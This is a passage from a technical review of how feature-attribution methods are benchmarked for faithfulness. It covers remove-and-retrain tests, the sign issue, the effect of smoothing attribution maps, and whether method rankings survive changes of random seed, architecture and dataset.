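No method is best in every case. On SNLI, integrated gradients is worse than random for the BiLSTM but the best method for RoBERTa. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the task and the model. They also question whether integrated gradients is worth the extra computation, since using 50 gradients for each text often scored no better than using one.

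Many of the differences are uncertain. For RoBERTa on Diabetes, the 95% interval for the gradient method runs from 38 to 72, and on bAbI-3 the interval for integrated gradients runs from −77 to −10. The low scores on Anemia may mean that the methods are unfaithful there, or that the records, which average more than 2,000 tokens, repeat the relevant facts so often that no ranking could score well.

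Recursion made the most difference on Diabetes. The gradient method and input times gradient did not clearly beat random masking for either architecture with ordinary ROAR, but they did with Recursive ROAR, as did integrated gradients for RoBERTa.

Masking 10% of the tokens at once can still leave redundant words behind, because the attributions are not updated within a step. Madsen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment masking one token at a time, up to ten tokens, and updating the attributions after each one. For RoBERTa on bAbI-3, performance with the gradient method fell to about 30% after ten tokens, whereas masking about 30 tokens in a single step had left it at 65%. Running the full test one token at a time would require a new model for every token, which they consider infeasible.

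#### What recursion gives up

Recursive ROAR uses an attribution for the original model only to choose the first deletion. It chooses each later deletion using an attribution for a new model trained on altered data. In the three-feature example, it deletes $x_2$ because the second model uses that feature, whether or not the first model did.

As a result, Recursive ROAR can miss errors in a method's explanation of the original model. Suppose a method wrongly assigns $(0,1,0)$ to the single-feature model, crediting the copy that the model ignores. The test deletes $x_2$ and trains a new model, which has to use $x_1$. If the method explains this second model correctly, the next deletion removes $x_1$, accuracy falls to 50%, and the wrong attribution gets the same score as the exact one.

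This may be acceptable when choosing a method for a given architecture, but not when checking an explanation of one model. A later paper, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023), also recomputes attributions because of redundancy, but only on the test set, which takes less computation.

### Residual information and the sign of a score

Cai and colleagues give a more general account of why ROAR underrates explanations. An attribution describes what a model has learned, but ROAR gives a good score only if the deletion removes nearly everything in the data that predicts the label. They call whatever remains residual information. Its possible causes are the model's failure to learn some useful features, redundancy among the features, and what they call the sign issue.

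The sign issue leaks class information because grass remains only in the cow photographs, where its score is negative. Suppose grass originally appears in 50 photographs of cows, 90 of sheep and none of other animals. The deletion then raises the probability that a photograph with grass shows a cow from 36% (50/140) to 100%.

Cai and colleagues prove that the deletion increases the mutual information between such a shared feature and the class that keeps it. The proof uses an approximation and assumes the shared feature is more common than the class, so it doesn't cover every case. Madsen and colleagues had described the same leak in text, where masking "bad" only in negative reviews turns the word into a sign of a positive review. They argue that the leak can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

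Even parts of the object itself can receive negative scores. Classifiers usually convert their raw class scores to probabilities with the softmax function. These probabilities sum to 1, so one class's probability can rise only if another's falls. Suppose cow and sheep are the only classes and start with equal raw scores, so each has a probability of 50%. A patch of fur then adds 1 to the cow score and 2 to the sheep score. The probability of "cow" falls to 27% even though the patch raised the cow score, so a correct attribution for that probability is negative. Cai and colleagues call this kind of feature a weak positive contributor.

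Ranking features by absolute score deals with the sign issue but not with redundancy. In the single-feature model, $x_2$ scores zero, so it still ties with $x_3$.

#### Keeping features instead of removing them

Cai and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the highest-scoring features and delete the rest, so that higher accuracy means a better attribution. They test three versions:

- Keep and retrain (KEAR) trains a new model from scratch on the features that remain.
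- Keep and fine-tune (KAFT) starts from the weights of the explained model and continues training on the altered data.
- Keep and fine-tune the classification head (KAFT-C) retrains only the final layer and freezes all the others.

With the exact attributions in the three-feature example, keeping the top feature preserves a copy of the label for both models, so both reach 100% accuracy and redundancy no longer lowers the score of a faithful explanation. But with keep and retrain, the wrong attribution $(0,1,0)$ for the single-feature model also reaches 100%, because the new model can learn to use $x_2$. Keep and fine-tune has the same weakness if training continues long enough.

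Freezing the earlier layers can expose the error. Suppose a hidden layer computes $x_1$ and the head maps it to a class. If only $x_2$ remains, the hidden layer outputs zero for every data point, and no change to the head can recover the label. The wrong attribution then scores 50%, while the exact one scores 100%. Of the three versions, the one with frozen layers is the most closely tied to the explained model.

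Cai and colleagues compared these tests on three small image datasets. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with 90% of the pixels deleted. The last row shows a companion test, which deletes the features with the largest absolute scores and then retrains only the head.

| Test | Better score | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | Lower | 63.34 | 74.05 | 84.16 | 79.54 |
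| Keep and retrain | Higher | 63.34 | 72.58 | 83.45 | 83.86 |
| Keep and fine-tune | Higher | 42.17 | 46.35 | 62.52 | 69.99 |
| Keep and fine-tune the head | Higher | 19.12 | 19.81 | 23.89 | 31.57 |
| Remove by size and fine-tune the head | Lower | 19.12 | 20.04 | 20.30 | 19.65 |

The top two rows are consistent with the account of the sign issue. ROAR leaves only the lowest-scoring tenth of the pixels, while keep and retrain leaves only the highest-scoring tenth. For SmoothGrad, the two tenths are about equally useful to a new model, which reaches 84.16% accuracy with the lowest-scoring tenth and 83.45% with the highest.

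Cai and colleagues report that integrated gradients came first in every version of the keep test. But its lead over SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10 with full retraining was only 0.41 points, less than either method's standard deviation across repetitions. In the last row, all three methods were slightly worse than random.

In the random deletion column, accuracy falls from 63% with full retraining to 19% when only the head can change, even though the images retain the same amount of information in every row. The fine-tuned models were also trained on fewer images, which probably accounts for part of the fall. But freezing layers also brings back some of the problem that retraining was meant to solve, because the frozen layers have to process images unlike any they were trained on.

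#### The disagreement over keep and retrain

Hooker and colleagues had already tried keep and retrain and dismissed it as a poor way to tell methods apart. Cai and colleagues reply that the comparison was unfair, since ROAR seemed to separate methods well only because some had signed scores and others did not. The original ImageNet figures support this reply. Both columns below leave 10% of the pixels in place.

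| Ranking | Keep the top 10% (higher is better) | Remove the top 90% (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.60 | 63.53 |
| Gradient | 67.63 | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 70.38 | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 71.03 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradients | 63.25 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad, on gradients | 53.38 | 10.41 |

The three basic methods, which all have signed scores, are 3.4 points apart in the keep test and 3.6 points apart in ROAR, so the two tests separate them about equally well. The keep test also reverses the best-known result of the original benchmark. All three basic methods beat the random ranking, by 4 to 25 points across the three datasets, and the two methods that won under ROAR ranked below all the basic methods on every dataset.

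The shape of the deletions is a likely reason. A basic method keeps a scattered tenth of the pixels, which gives a rough view of the whole picture, but SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad keeps a compact tenth, which may show only part of the object. If so, compact selections score better on ROAR and scattered ones score better on the keep test, for reasons that have little to do with faithfulness.

#### ImageNet and the choice of a reference

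For pretrained ImageNet models, Cai and colleagues combined the two head-only tests by measuring the area between the accuracy curve for keeping high-scoring features and the curve for removing them. A larger area means the attribution separates relevant from irrelevant features more clearly. Integrated gradients scored 21.50 on a ResNet50 but 3.31 on SwinT, a transformer model. A smoothed version, which adds noise along the path from the baseline, scored about 30 on both.

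One proposed explanation for the failure of integrated gradients on SwinT is that positive and negative gradients cancelled along the path. For example, the function $(x_1-x_2)^2$ is zero everywhere on the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, so integrated gradients assigns zero to both features at $(1,1)$, even though changing either one would change the output. This limitation of the method could explain the result.

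The argument for the benchmark is partly circular. Cai and colleagues expect, on theoretical grounds, that integrated gradients will do well, and they treat its success on the small datasets as evidence that their tests work. When it does badly on SwinT, they blame the method rather than the test. They also show heat maps in which it highlights uninformative parts of the image, but these maps could still be faithful to a model that relies on those parts.

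### Better scores with less information about the model

Song and colleagues approach the problem from information theory. Let $A$ be an attribution map for an image $X$, and let $Z$ stand for the explained model and the attribution method together. Now process the map into a new one, $\tilde A$, without looking at the image, the label, the model or the method. By the data processing inequality, which states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source,

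$$I(Z;\tilde A\mid X)\le I(Z;A\mid X),$$

where $I$ is mutual information for a given image. If the ROAR score improves after this kind of processing, the improvement cannot come from a better account of the model.

#### The two-bit counterexample

Their two-pixel case proves that this can happen. The pixels, $X_1$ and $X_2$, are independent fair coin flips with values 0 and 1, and the label is $X_1$. The variable $Z$ is also a coin flip and determines the attribution map, which is $(2,1)$ if $Z=1$ and $(1,2)$ if $Z=2$. The map reveals $Z$, so it contains one bit of information about the model.

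ROAR deletes the higher-scoring pixel. Suppose each seed fixes $Z$ for the whole dataset. When $Z=1$, the deletion removes the label and the evaluator model's accuracy is 50%. When $Z=2$, the label remains and accuracy is 100%. Average accuracy over seeds is 75%.

Replacing each map $(A_1,A_2)$ with $(A_1+A_2,\;A_1+A_2-\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number, always gives $(3,3-\varepsilon)$, because the entries of both original maps add up to 3. This map contains no information about $Z$, yet accuracy is now 50% for every seed, because ROAR always deletes the label.

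The processing improves the ROAR score only because the pixel it favours happens to contain the label. If the label were $X_2$, the same formula would raise accuracy to 100%. The theorem therefore shows that a better ROAR score need not mean more information about the model, but it does not show how often this happens with real images.

#### Blurring real attribution maps

Song and colleagues used two simple filters: a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel, and max-pooling, which replaces each score with the largest score in the surrounding 3-by-3 square. They tested nine maps on three datasets at removal fractions of 10, 30 and 50%, for 81 comparisons per filter.

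Max-pooling improved the average ROAR score in 74 comparisons and blurring in 76. Under ROAD (RemOve And Debias), a variant by Rong and colleagues that reduces the information leaked by the shape of the deleted area, the filters helped in 76 and 78 comparisons. These counts don't reflect the size of the improvement, which was sometimes small, and the comparisons are not independent because they share datasets and maps. Still, the direction was consistent. Grad-CAM was the main exception, probably because its maps are already so coarse that a small filter hardly changes them.

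On CUB-200, the gap between scattered random pixels and a random rectangle appears at every removal fraction:

| Pixels deleted | Accuracy with scattered pixels (%) | Accuracy with one rectangle (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56 | 65.86 |
| 30% | 72.69 | 43.84 |
| 50% | 70.99 | 28.15 |
| 70% | 67.72 | 17.05 |
| 90% | 61.95 | 5.33 |

A random rectangle covering 10% of the image did more damage than scattered deletions covering 70%.

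Song and colleagues also compared the ROAR scores of different methods with the total variation of their maps, which measures how much the values change between neighbouring pixels. Smoother maps had better scores, and a linear fit explained 82 to 95% of the variance in accuracy, depending on the dataset and removal fraction. The filters and random rectangles change the shape of the deletion without adding any information about the model, which makes it less likely that smoother methods score better because they are more faithful. The correlation alone could not rule out that explanation.

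#### Why blurring helps

Redundancy probably explains much of this bias. Neighbouring pixels tend to carry similar information, so when deletions are scattered, a new network can recover what was lost from the pixels next to them. A compact deletion removes those neighbours too.

The three-feature example shows the same effect. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be neighbouring pixels and $x_3$ a pixel elsewhere in the image. Blurring the exact attribution of the single-feature model changes it from $(1,0,0)$ to something like $(0.7,0.3,0)$. The blurred map is less accurate because it assigns importance to a pixel the model doesn't use. But the two highest-ranked pixels are now the two copies of the label, so removing them lowers retrained accuracy to 50%, the best possible result on the benchmark.

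### Averaging reduces variance but not bias

Averaging over more explained models and evaluator models reduces the variation caused by seeds, but not the bias from redundancy and from the shape of the deletions, because that bias shifts the average itself.

Suppose half of all seeds produce the single-feature model and half the split model, and the code breaks ties once per run. The exact method then scores 50% in three quarters of the runs and 100% in the rest, for a mean of 62.5% and a standard deviation of about 22 points. The method that ignores the model and uses only correlations always scores 50%. The two methods will probably tie in a single run, but averaging over more seeds makes the wrong ranking more likely. With 100 explained models, the standard error of the exact method's mean is only about 2 points, and the exact method will almost certainly rank below the correlation method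 because its mean is higher.

The size of this bias depends on the training recipe. As in the two-weight example, weight decay would make every seed produce the split model. The exact method would then score 50% and tie with the correlation method. So even a method that explains every model perfectly can look more or less faithful depending on how the recipe divides weight among redundant features.

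Song and colleagues still consider ROAR useful, but recommend reporting the total variation of the attribution maps alongside the scores. Readers could then check whether a new method beats an old one by more than would be expected from its smoother maps.

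## Whether rankings of attribution methods survive a change of seed

A new seed can change every attribution method's score without changing the ranking. Suppose ROAR gives three methods accuracies of 40, 45 and 50% with one explained model. If a second seed gives 46, 51 and 56%, the ranking is the same. If it gives 46, 43 and 50%, the first two methods have swapped places. Only this second kind of change, a ranking reversal, matters to someone who just wants to know which method is better.

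A reversal is more likely when the gap between two methods is small compared with how much a seed can favour one of them. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between their average scores over all seeds, and let $\sigma_v$ again be the standard deviation of the seed's separate effect on each method. If these effects are independent and normally distributed, and retraining noise is negligible, the ranking from a single explained model is wrong with probability $\Phi\big(-\Delta/(\sqrt2\,\sigma_v)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

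| Gap between the methods | One seed gives the wrong order | Two seeds give opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma_v$ | 24% | 36% |
| $2\sigma_v$ | 8% | 14% |
| $3\sigma_v$ | 2% | 3% |

Benchmarks usually compare more than two methods. Eight methods make 28 pairs, so a new seed may well reverse the order of a few pairs with close scores, even if the best and worst methods never swap.

Counting ranking reversals directly requires training copies of a model with different seeds, scoring several methods on each copy and comparing the rankings. The remove-and-retrain benchmarks described so far either explained a single model or reported averages over seeds, so they don't provide this comparison. The closest evidence comes from three studies that used other tests and didn't report a separate ranking for each seed.

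### Models that differ only in their seed

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained 16 pairs of classifiers, one for each combination of four pretrained language models and four datasets. The two classifiers in a pair differed only in the initial weights of the layers added on top of the language model. They gave the same answer on 88 to 98% of test texts.

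For texts on which both classifiers agreed, Zafar and colleagues compared the top quarter of tokens in the two attributions using Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Similarity averaged 68% for the gradient method, 67% for SmoothGrad, 65% for KernelSHAP and 56% for integrated gradients. Two random lists would average about 14%. For lists of equal length, a similarity of 56% means they share about 72% of their tokens. The seed therefore changed a substantial minority of the top tokens for every method.

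They also measured faithfulness by replacing tokens with an "unknown word" token, in order of importance, until the prediction changed. Their infidelity score is the percentage of tokens they had to replace, and lower is better. They report this score for only one trained classifier in each pair, so their results don't show whether the methods would have ranked differently with the other seed.

The scores do suggest which rankings a new seed could change. KernelSHAP came first on all 16 classifiers, by 2 to 35 points. These classifiers differ in much more than their seeds, so KernelSHAP would probably still come first in most cases with a new seed. The gradient method and SmoothGrad were never more than 4 points apart, so a new seed could plausibly reverse their order.

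The comparison between integrated gradients and the gradient method also depended on how each token's score was calculated. Each token enters the network as a vector, so both methods return a vector for each token, which has to be reduced to a single score. Zafar and colleagues mainly used the vector's length, but also tried its dot product with the token's input vector. They repeated the length version on untrained classifiers, which kept the pretrained language model but had random weights in the added layers. The table gives the number of combinations, out of 16, in which each method had the lower infidelity.

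| Classifier | Token score | Integrated gradients better | Tie | Gradient better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Vector length | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Trained | Dot product | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Untrained | Vector length | 6 | 1 | 9 |

Switching to the dot product reversed most of the comparisons even with the same seed, although both methods then usually did about as badly as a random ranking. A study of seeds would need to hold this choice fixed.

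Zafar and colleagues consider it a failure that attributions beat random rankings even on untrained classifiers. That seems too harsh, because an untrained network's output still depends on its input, and a faithful attribution should identify the tokens that affect it. Their similarity results are more worrying. For the gradient method, the top tokens of a trained and an untrained classifier were about as similar (69%) as those of two classifiers trained from different seeds (68%). The method's stability across seeds may therefore come mostly from the shared language model rather than from what the classifiers learned. For KernelSHAP, the similarity was 29% between trained and untrained classifiers, compared with 65% between seeds.

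Seeds probably affect some attribution methods more than others, and rankings can reverse only if they do. Woerl (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, found that random initial weights add noise to image attributions from SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients, but affect Grad-CAM less when it uses the top layer. The noise increased with network depth and was weaker in wide networks. These results concern the attribution maps, so they don't show how much the noise affects benchmark scores.

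#### Quality scores for each trained model

Watson and colleagues, who found low consistency between seeds on digits and X-rays, also scored the quality of the attributions for each model. They used three measures:

- Infidelity, which they define differently from Zafar and colleagues, compares the change in output that an attribution predicts with the actual change.
- Sensitivity is how much the attribution changes when the input changes slightly.
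- Explanation accuracy is the accuracy of a new classifier trained on the attributions instead of the images, so it also depends on the new classifier's seed.

If $I$ is a change to the input $x$ and $\phi$ is the attribution, their infidelity is

$$\mathbb E_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big].$$

Infidelity can shift between seeds merely because the scale of the network's raw outputs changes. Doubling all of these outputs also doubles the network's gradients, SHAP values and integrated gradients, so the infidelity of all three quadruples. A seed that happens to produce larger raw outputs would make all three methods look worse but leave their order unchanged.

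Watson and colleagues used the scores to check whether poor attributions could explain the low consistency, not to rank SHAP against integrated gradients. Across their experiments, consistency correlated at only 0.4 with infidelity and −0.3 with sensitivity. They conclude that these quality measures cannot detect inconsistency between models. That makes sense, because the measures are computed for each attribution against its own model. In the two-weight example, the gradient has zero infidelity for both run A and run B, even though it assigns all the credit to a different feature in each.

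#### Averages over ten seeds

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) trained ten BERT classifiers with different seeds on each of six text datasets. They scored attribution methods by comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and averaged the scores over the seeds. Their significance tests resampled both the test texts and the seeds, so a significant difference between two methods suggests that their average scores would fall in the same order with another ten seeds.

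The paper's own method, parallel local search, starts from ten random sets of tokens and tries small changes to each, keeping those that improve the score. In the main results, which cover five datasets and two training recipes, it had the best average in all ten comparisons of sufficiency and in nine of the ten comparisons of comprehensiveness. Part of this advantage arises because the method searches directly for the best value of the measure that the benchmark uses.

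One method can reliably beat another on average and still lose on many individual seeds. Suppose the gap between two methods varies normally across seeds with standard deviation $\sigma_d$. With ten seeds, an average gap that is just significant at the 5% level is about $1.96\,\sigma_d/\sqrt{10}=0.62\,\sigma_d$. If that is the true gap, a single seed would reverse it with a probability of 27%. The probability would be lower if some of the uncertainty came from the choice of test texts. A user who explains only one model therefore can't assume that the method with the best average is best for that model.

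### Why inference-time scores depend on the seed

Inference-time tests query the explained model on texts with missing words, and its training data may not have included such texts. Hase and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words. The test replaces the word with a mask token. The training data contain no mask tokens, so they don't determine the classifier's output for one.

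For example, models trained from two seeds might both give the word "good" a 95% probability of being positive. If the first model gives the mask token 90% and the second gives it 20%, comprehensiveness is 5 points for the first and 75 for the second. With only one word to remove, every attribution method gets the same score, so changing the seed shifts all the scores equally. In a longer text, methods mask different words, and the effect of the masks can depend on the words that remain. Changing the seed could then raise one method's score more than another's.

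Hase and colleagues argue that this makes the scores misleading, because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, not its random seed. Their remedy, counterfactual training, adds a second copy of each text to the training batch, with the same label but at least half of the tokens removed at random. This lowered accuracy on intact texts by an average of 0.7 points and raised accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points.

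Their confidence intervals suggest that counterfactual training also makes comprehensiveness less dependent on the seed. In the main results, 39 of the 40 comprehensiveness intervals were narrower after counterfactual training. The widest interval with ordinary training was for parallel local search on Evidence Inference, a dataset of clinical trial reports, where the score fell from 56.3 ± 9.8 to 38.7 ± 3.9.

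The choice of test texts can't explain the wider interval. If each fall in confidence lies between 0 and 100 points, the 500 texts can contribute at most about ±4.4. The remainder implies a standard deviation between seeds of roughly 14 points or more. After counterfactual training, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of at most about 6 points. Some of the narrowing may be due to the lower scores, which leave less room for variation. The results for sufficiency were also less clear, since 17 of 40 intervals widened.

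Counterfactual training can also reverse rankings. These are sufficiency scores on SNLI, where lower is better:

| Method | Ordinary training | Counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel local search | −1.7 ± 1.1 | 14.2 ± 1.4 |
| Anchors | 11.9 ± 1.5 | 31.0 ± 1.9 |
| LIME | 20.0 ± 2.0 | 27.1 ± 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 ± 3.3 | 32.9 ± 2.4 |

On SNLI, Anchors, which looks for a small set of words that almost always preserves the prediction, beat LIME by 8 points with ordinary training and lost by 4 with counterfactual training. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, comprehensiveness fell by 5 to 25 points for all eight methods, but the rankings under the two kinds of training had a correlation of 0.93. Counterfactual training is a bigger change than a new seed, but the reversal on SNLI shows that rankings can depend on how a model handles missing words, which a seed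 also affects.

#### Models whose predictions never change

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, give an extreme example of how differently two models can respond to masking. Their BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, trained to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia, had similar F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 90.3 and 90.7. They then masked tokens one at a time, in the order given by integrated gradients, until the prediction changed. BERT's prediction never changed for 9% of the comments, compared with 86% for RoBERTa.

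This does not necessarily mean that the attributions for RoBERTa were worse. About 91% of the comments were inoffensive, and deleting words from an inoffensive comment is unlikely to make it toxic. The model's confidence can also recover as more words are removed. In an excerpt from a film review, masking the three most important words lowered the confidence in "positive" from 99% to 72%, but masking two more raised it to 95%.

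Crothers and colleagues conclude that researchers can use these tests to compare attributions of the same model, but not to compare models. But a model like this RoBERTa classifier also makes it harder to compare attribution methods. Suppose a fraction $q$ of texts never change class, whatever the order of masking. Every method gets the worst possible score on those texts, so the overall gap between two methods is $1-q$ times the gap on the remaining texts. A gap of 10 points on the remaining texts would become 9.1 points with BERT but 1.4 with RoBERTa. Detecting the gap would take roughly 6.5 times as many texts with RoBERTa as with BERT.

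These two classifiers differ in architecture, so the experiment doesn't show how much a seed matters. Crothers and colleagues also write that scores vary dramatically with initial weights, but they cite earlier work for this and don't test it. In the study by Zafar and colleagues, one untrained classifier always predicted the same class, which they attribute to its particular initial weights. Every method, including random ranking, had an infidelity of 99 or 100% on this classifier, so the test could not distinguish between them. Training would normally prevent such an extreme result.

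### Different architectures and datasets

Researchers have studied changes of architecture and dataset more directly. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods on 13 trained image classifiers, covering six architectures and four datasets. They removed pixels without retraining, starting with either the most or the least important, which gave 26 test cases. They calculated the rank correlation between test cases and called correlations above 0.8 strong.

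| What differed between the two test cases | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| Architecture | 2 of 18 |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Which pixels they removed first | 0 of 9 |

With eight methods, the threshold of 0.8 is fairly strict. If one method falls from first to fifth and the others keep their order, the correlation is 0.76, so a correlation below the threshold doesn't always mean that the whole ranking has changed. But some rankings did change a lot. When the most important pixels were removed first, guided backpropagation did very well for a VGG-19 network on ImageNet but was third worst for the same architecture on Food 101. ROAD did not solve the problem, as Duan and colleagues tried it on four test cases and found no strong correlation between any two of them. Retraining doesn't seem to solve it either, since rankings also varied between architectures in Madsen and colleagues' Recursive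 ROAR and in Cai and colleagues' tests with a retrained classification head.

Each combination of architecture and dataset had only one trained network, so these comparisons also include any effect of the seed. Suppose the rankings from a ResNet-18 and a VGG-19 have a correlation of 0.6. If the rankings from two ResNet-18 networks with different seeds also had a correlation of 0.6, the architecture might not matter at all. If that correlation were 0.95, the architecture would explain most of the disagreement. Training each network again with a different seed would have distinguished these cases. The seven strong correlations do show that some rankings survive changes much larger than a new seed.

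Duan and colleagues combine all 26 rankings into a single leaderboard, Meta-Rank. For each pair of methods, they calculate the log-odds that one beats the other in a test case, then find scores whose differences match these log-odds. Input times gradient came first with 2.32 and integrated gradients second with 2.07. This difference of 0.25 corresponds to input times gradient winning about 56% of the time, or roughly 15 of the 26 cases, which could easily be chance. Last place is more secure because deconvolution, an early relative of guided backpropagation, scored 3.0 below the next method, which corresponds to losing to it about 95% of the time.

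### Checkpoints from the same training run

Rankings were much more stable within a single run. Duan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on satellite images and ranked the eight methods after 50, 100, 150 and 200 epochs. The final ranking had only one difference from those at epochs 100 and 150, and slightly more from the ranking at epoch 50, whichever pixels they removed first. They conclude that rankings stabilise quickly as a model converges.

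Agreement between checkpoints from one run is weak evidence that separate runs would agree, because the checkpoints share their initial weights and much of their training. In the two-weight example, feature $x_1$ has the larger weight at every step of run A, and $x_2$ does at every step of run B. The ranking of the two features is therefore the same at every checkpoint within a run, but reversed between the runs.

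Late checkpoints may also agree because the network has almost stopped changing. Duan and colleagues lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve. If it reached zero at epoch 200, the last 50 epochs contributed only 2.5% of the run's summed learning rate, and the last 100 contributed 18%. The networks at epochs 150 and 200 were therefore probably very similar.

The rankings did not change late in the training run, which suggests that the exact stopping point matters little for a benchmark. A change would have been more informative, because a ranking that changes late in a single run would probably also change between runs.

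### Reporting the best seed

A researcher who tries several seeds and reports only the best result can create a difference between equally good methods. If scores vary normally between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $n$ scores exceeds the average by an expected $c_n\sigma$, where

$$c_n=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

and $\varphi$ is the density of the normal distribution.

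| Number of seeds | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c_n$ | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 |

Suppose the standard deviation across seeds is 1.5 points. If a paper reports the best of five seeds for a new method but a single seed for an equally good baseline, the new method has an expected advantage of 1.7 points. The new method also wins five times out of six, because each of the six scores is equally likely to be the best. In the original ROAR benchmark, the gradient method beat integrated gradients by 1.45 points on ImageNet at 90% removal. Nothing suggests that Hooker and colleagues selected seeds, but doing so could easily produce a gap of that size.

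Testing both methods on the selected model removes only part of the bias. Let $\sigma_u$ again be the standard deviation of the seed's shared effect on both methods. Choosing the best of five seeds for the new method then gives it an expected advantage over the baseline of

$$\frac{1.16\,\sigma_v^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_v^2}} .$$

With $\sigma_u=2$ and $\sigma_v=1.5$, the new method's score improves by 2.9 points. The baseline improves by 1.9 points on the same model, which leaves a bias of about 1 point. Reporting each method's best seed is fairer, but it still favours the method whose scores vary more.

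Selecting the model by its accuracy introduces less bias than selecting it by its attribution score. If the two have a correlation of $\rho$, the bias is $\rho$ times as large. Jordan found that differences in test accuracy between seeds are mostly luck, so this correlation is probably small.

Hase and colleagues provide a real example of seed selection, though for accuracy rather than attribution scores. For one set of film reviews, they chose the most accurate of ten seeds on 872 validation texts and reported its accuracy on the same texts because test labels were unavailable. By Jordan's formula for two-class problems, accuracy should vary between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so the reported 92.9% is probably about 1 point too high. This doesn't affect their comparison of attribution methods, which averages over seeds.

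The same bias can arise without any choice of seed. Zafar and colleagues tried four noise levels for SmoothGrad and kept the one with the lowest infidelity. The gradient method has no such setting, so this selection may account for part of SmoothGrad's small lead over it.

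## Whether faithfulness belongs to a method or to one trained model

Runs A and B in the two-weight example both predict the target perfectly, but run A uses only the first feature and run B uses only the second. An attribution method that describes both models correctly has to give a different answer for each. The table compares this exact method with two bad ones at an input where both features equal 2. The even-split method always credits both features equally, and the swapped method always credits the feature the model ignores.

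| Method | Attribution for run A | Attribution for run B | Fall in the model's output when its top feature is set to zero | Error of a new model trained without that feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Even split | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 on average | 0 |
| Swapped | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The even-split method is the only one that gives the same attribution for both seeds, and it is wrong about both models. The exact and swapped methods vary equally across seeds. This variation therefore isn't evidence for or against a method unless each attribution is checked against the model it explains. Retraining can't provide that check here, because either feature alone is enough to predict the target.

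Let $F(m,f,x)$ be the faithfulness of method $m$'s explanation of model $f$ at input $x$. Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for this quantity and for two averages of it:

$$F(m,f,x),\qquad \mathbb E_x\big[F(m,f,x)\big],\qquad \mathbb E_f\,\mathbb E_x\big[F(m,f,x)\big].$$

The quantity on the left is a property of one explanation of one model. Averaging it over inputs gives a property of a method and a model together, and averaging over models as well gives a property of the method for some population of models. The exact method gets the best possible value of all three, because each of its attributions is compared with the model it explains before any averaging.

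### One explanation of one model

Jacovi and Goldberg start from the intuition that an interpretation should reflect the model's true reasoning process when it makes a decision. On this view, an explanation is a claim about a particular network, and whether it is true depends only on that network, however well or badly the same method explains others.

Credit decisions show the appeal of treating faithfulness as a property of one trained model. In the United States, a lender that refuses an application must state its principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues point to official guidance that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Suppose a lender retrains its model with a new seed, and the main reason for refusing the same applicant changes from high card balances to missed payments. A notice giving each reason can be accurate for the model that produced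 it. A notice that gave the most common reason among a hundred retrained models could be false, because only one of those models made the decision.

A faithful method can give different attributions for two models that make the same decisions, as with runs A and B, whose correct attributions have nothing in common. Jacovi and Goldberg list several assumptions behind existing faithfulness tests, including that similar decisions should have similar interpretations. This is reasonable for two similar inputs to one model, but if we applied it to two models, we would have to judge the exact method unfaithful.

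A more serious difficulty is that naming the model and the explanation may not be enough to determine whether the explanation is faithful. Shanklin and colleagues call faithfulness an incompletely specified relation. They write a faithfulness test of an explanation $e$ as

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e;x,s)=\mathcal A_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega;s)\big],$$

where $s$ is the model's score for the output being explained. The distribution $\nu$ determines which altered inputs the test compares with $x$. The rule $\ell$ judges whether the model's response to each one agrees with the explanation, and $\mathcal A$ combines these judgements, usually by taking their mean. Eight published tests fit this form, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which make different choices of $\nu$ and $\ell$.

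Their example shows why the choice matters. A model adds 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default if the applicant has both a short credit history and heavy use of available credit. It adds 3 for past delinquency and 2.5 for recent credit inquiries. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Those two do have the largest shares of the total, but if the record of credit use were wrong, correcting it would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor.

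Shanklin and colleagues reply that this doesn't make faithfulness arbitrary, because once someone states an explanation's claim, the model's behaviour determines whether it is true. The reply works, but it means that anyone who calls an explanation faithful has to state the claim as well as name the model.

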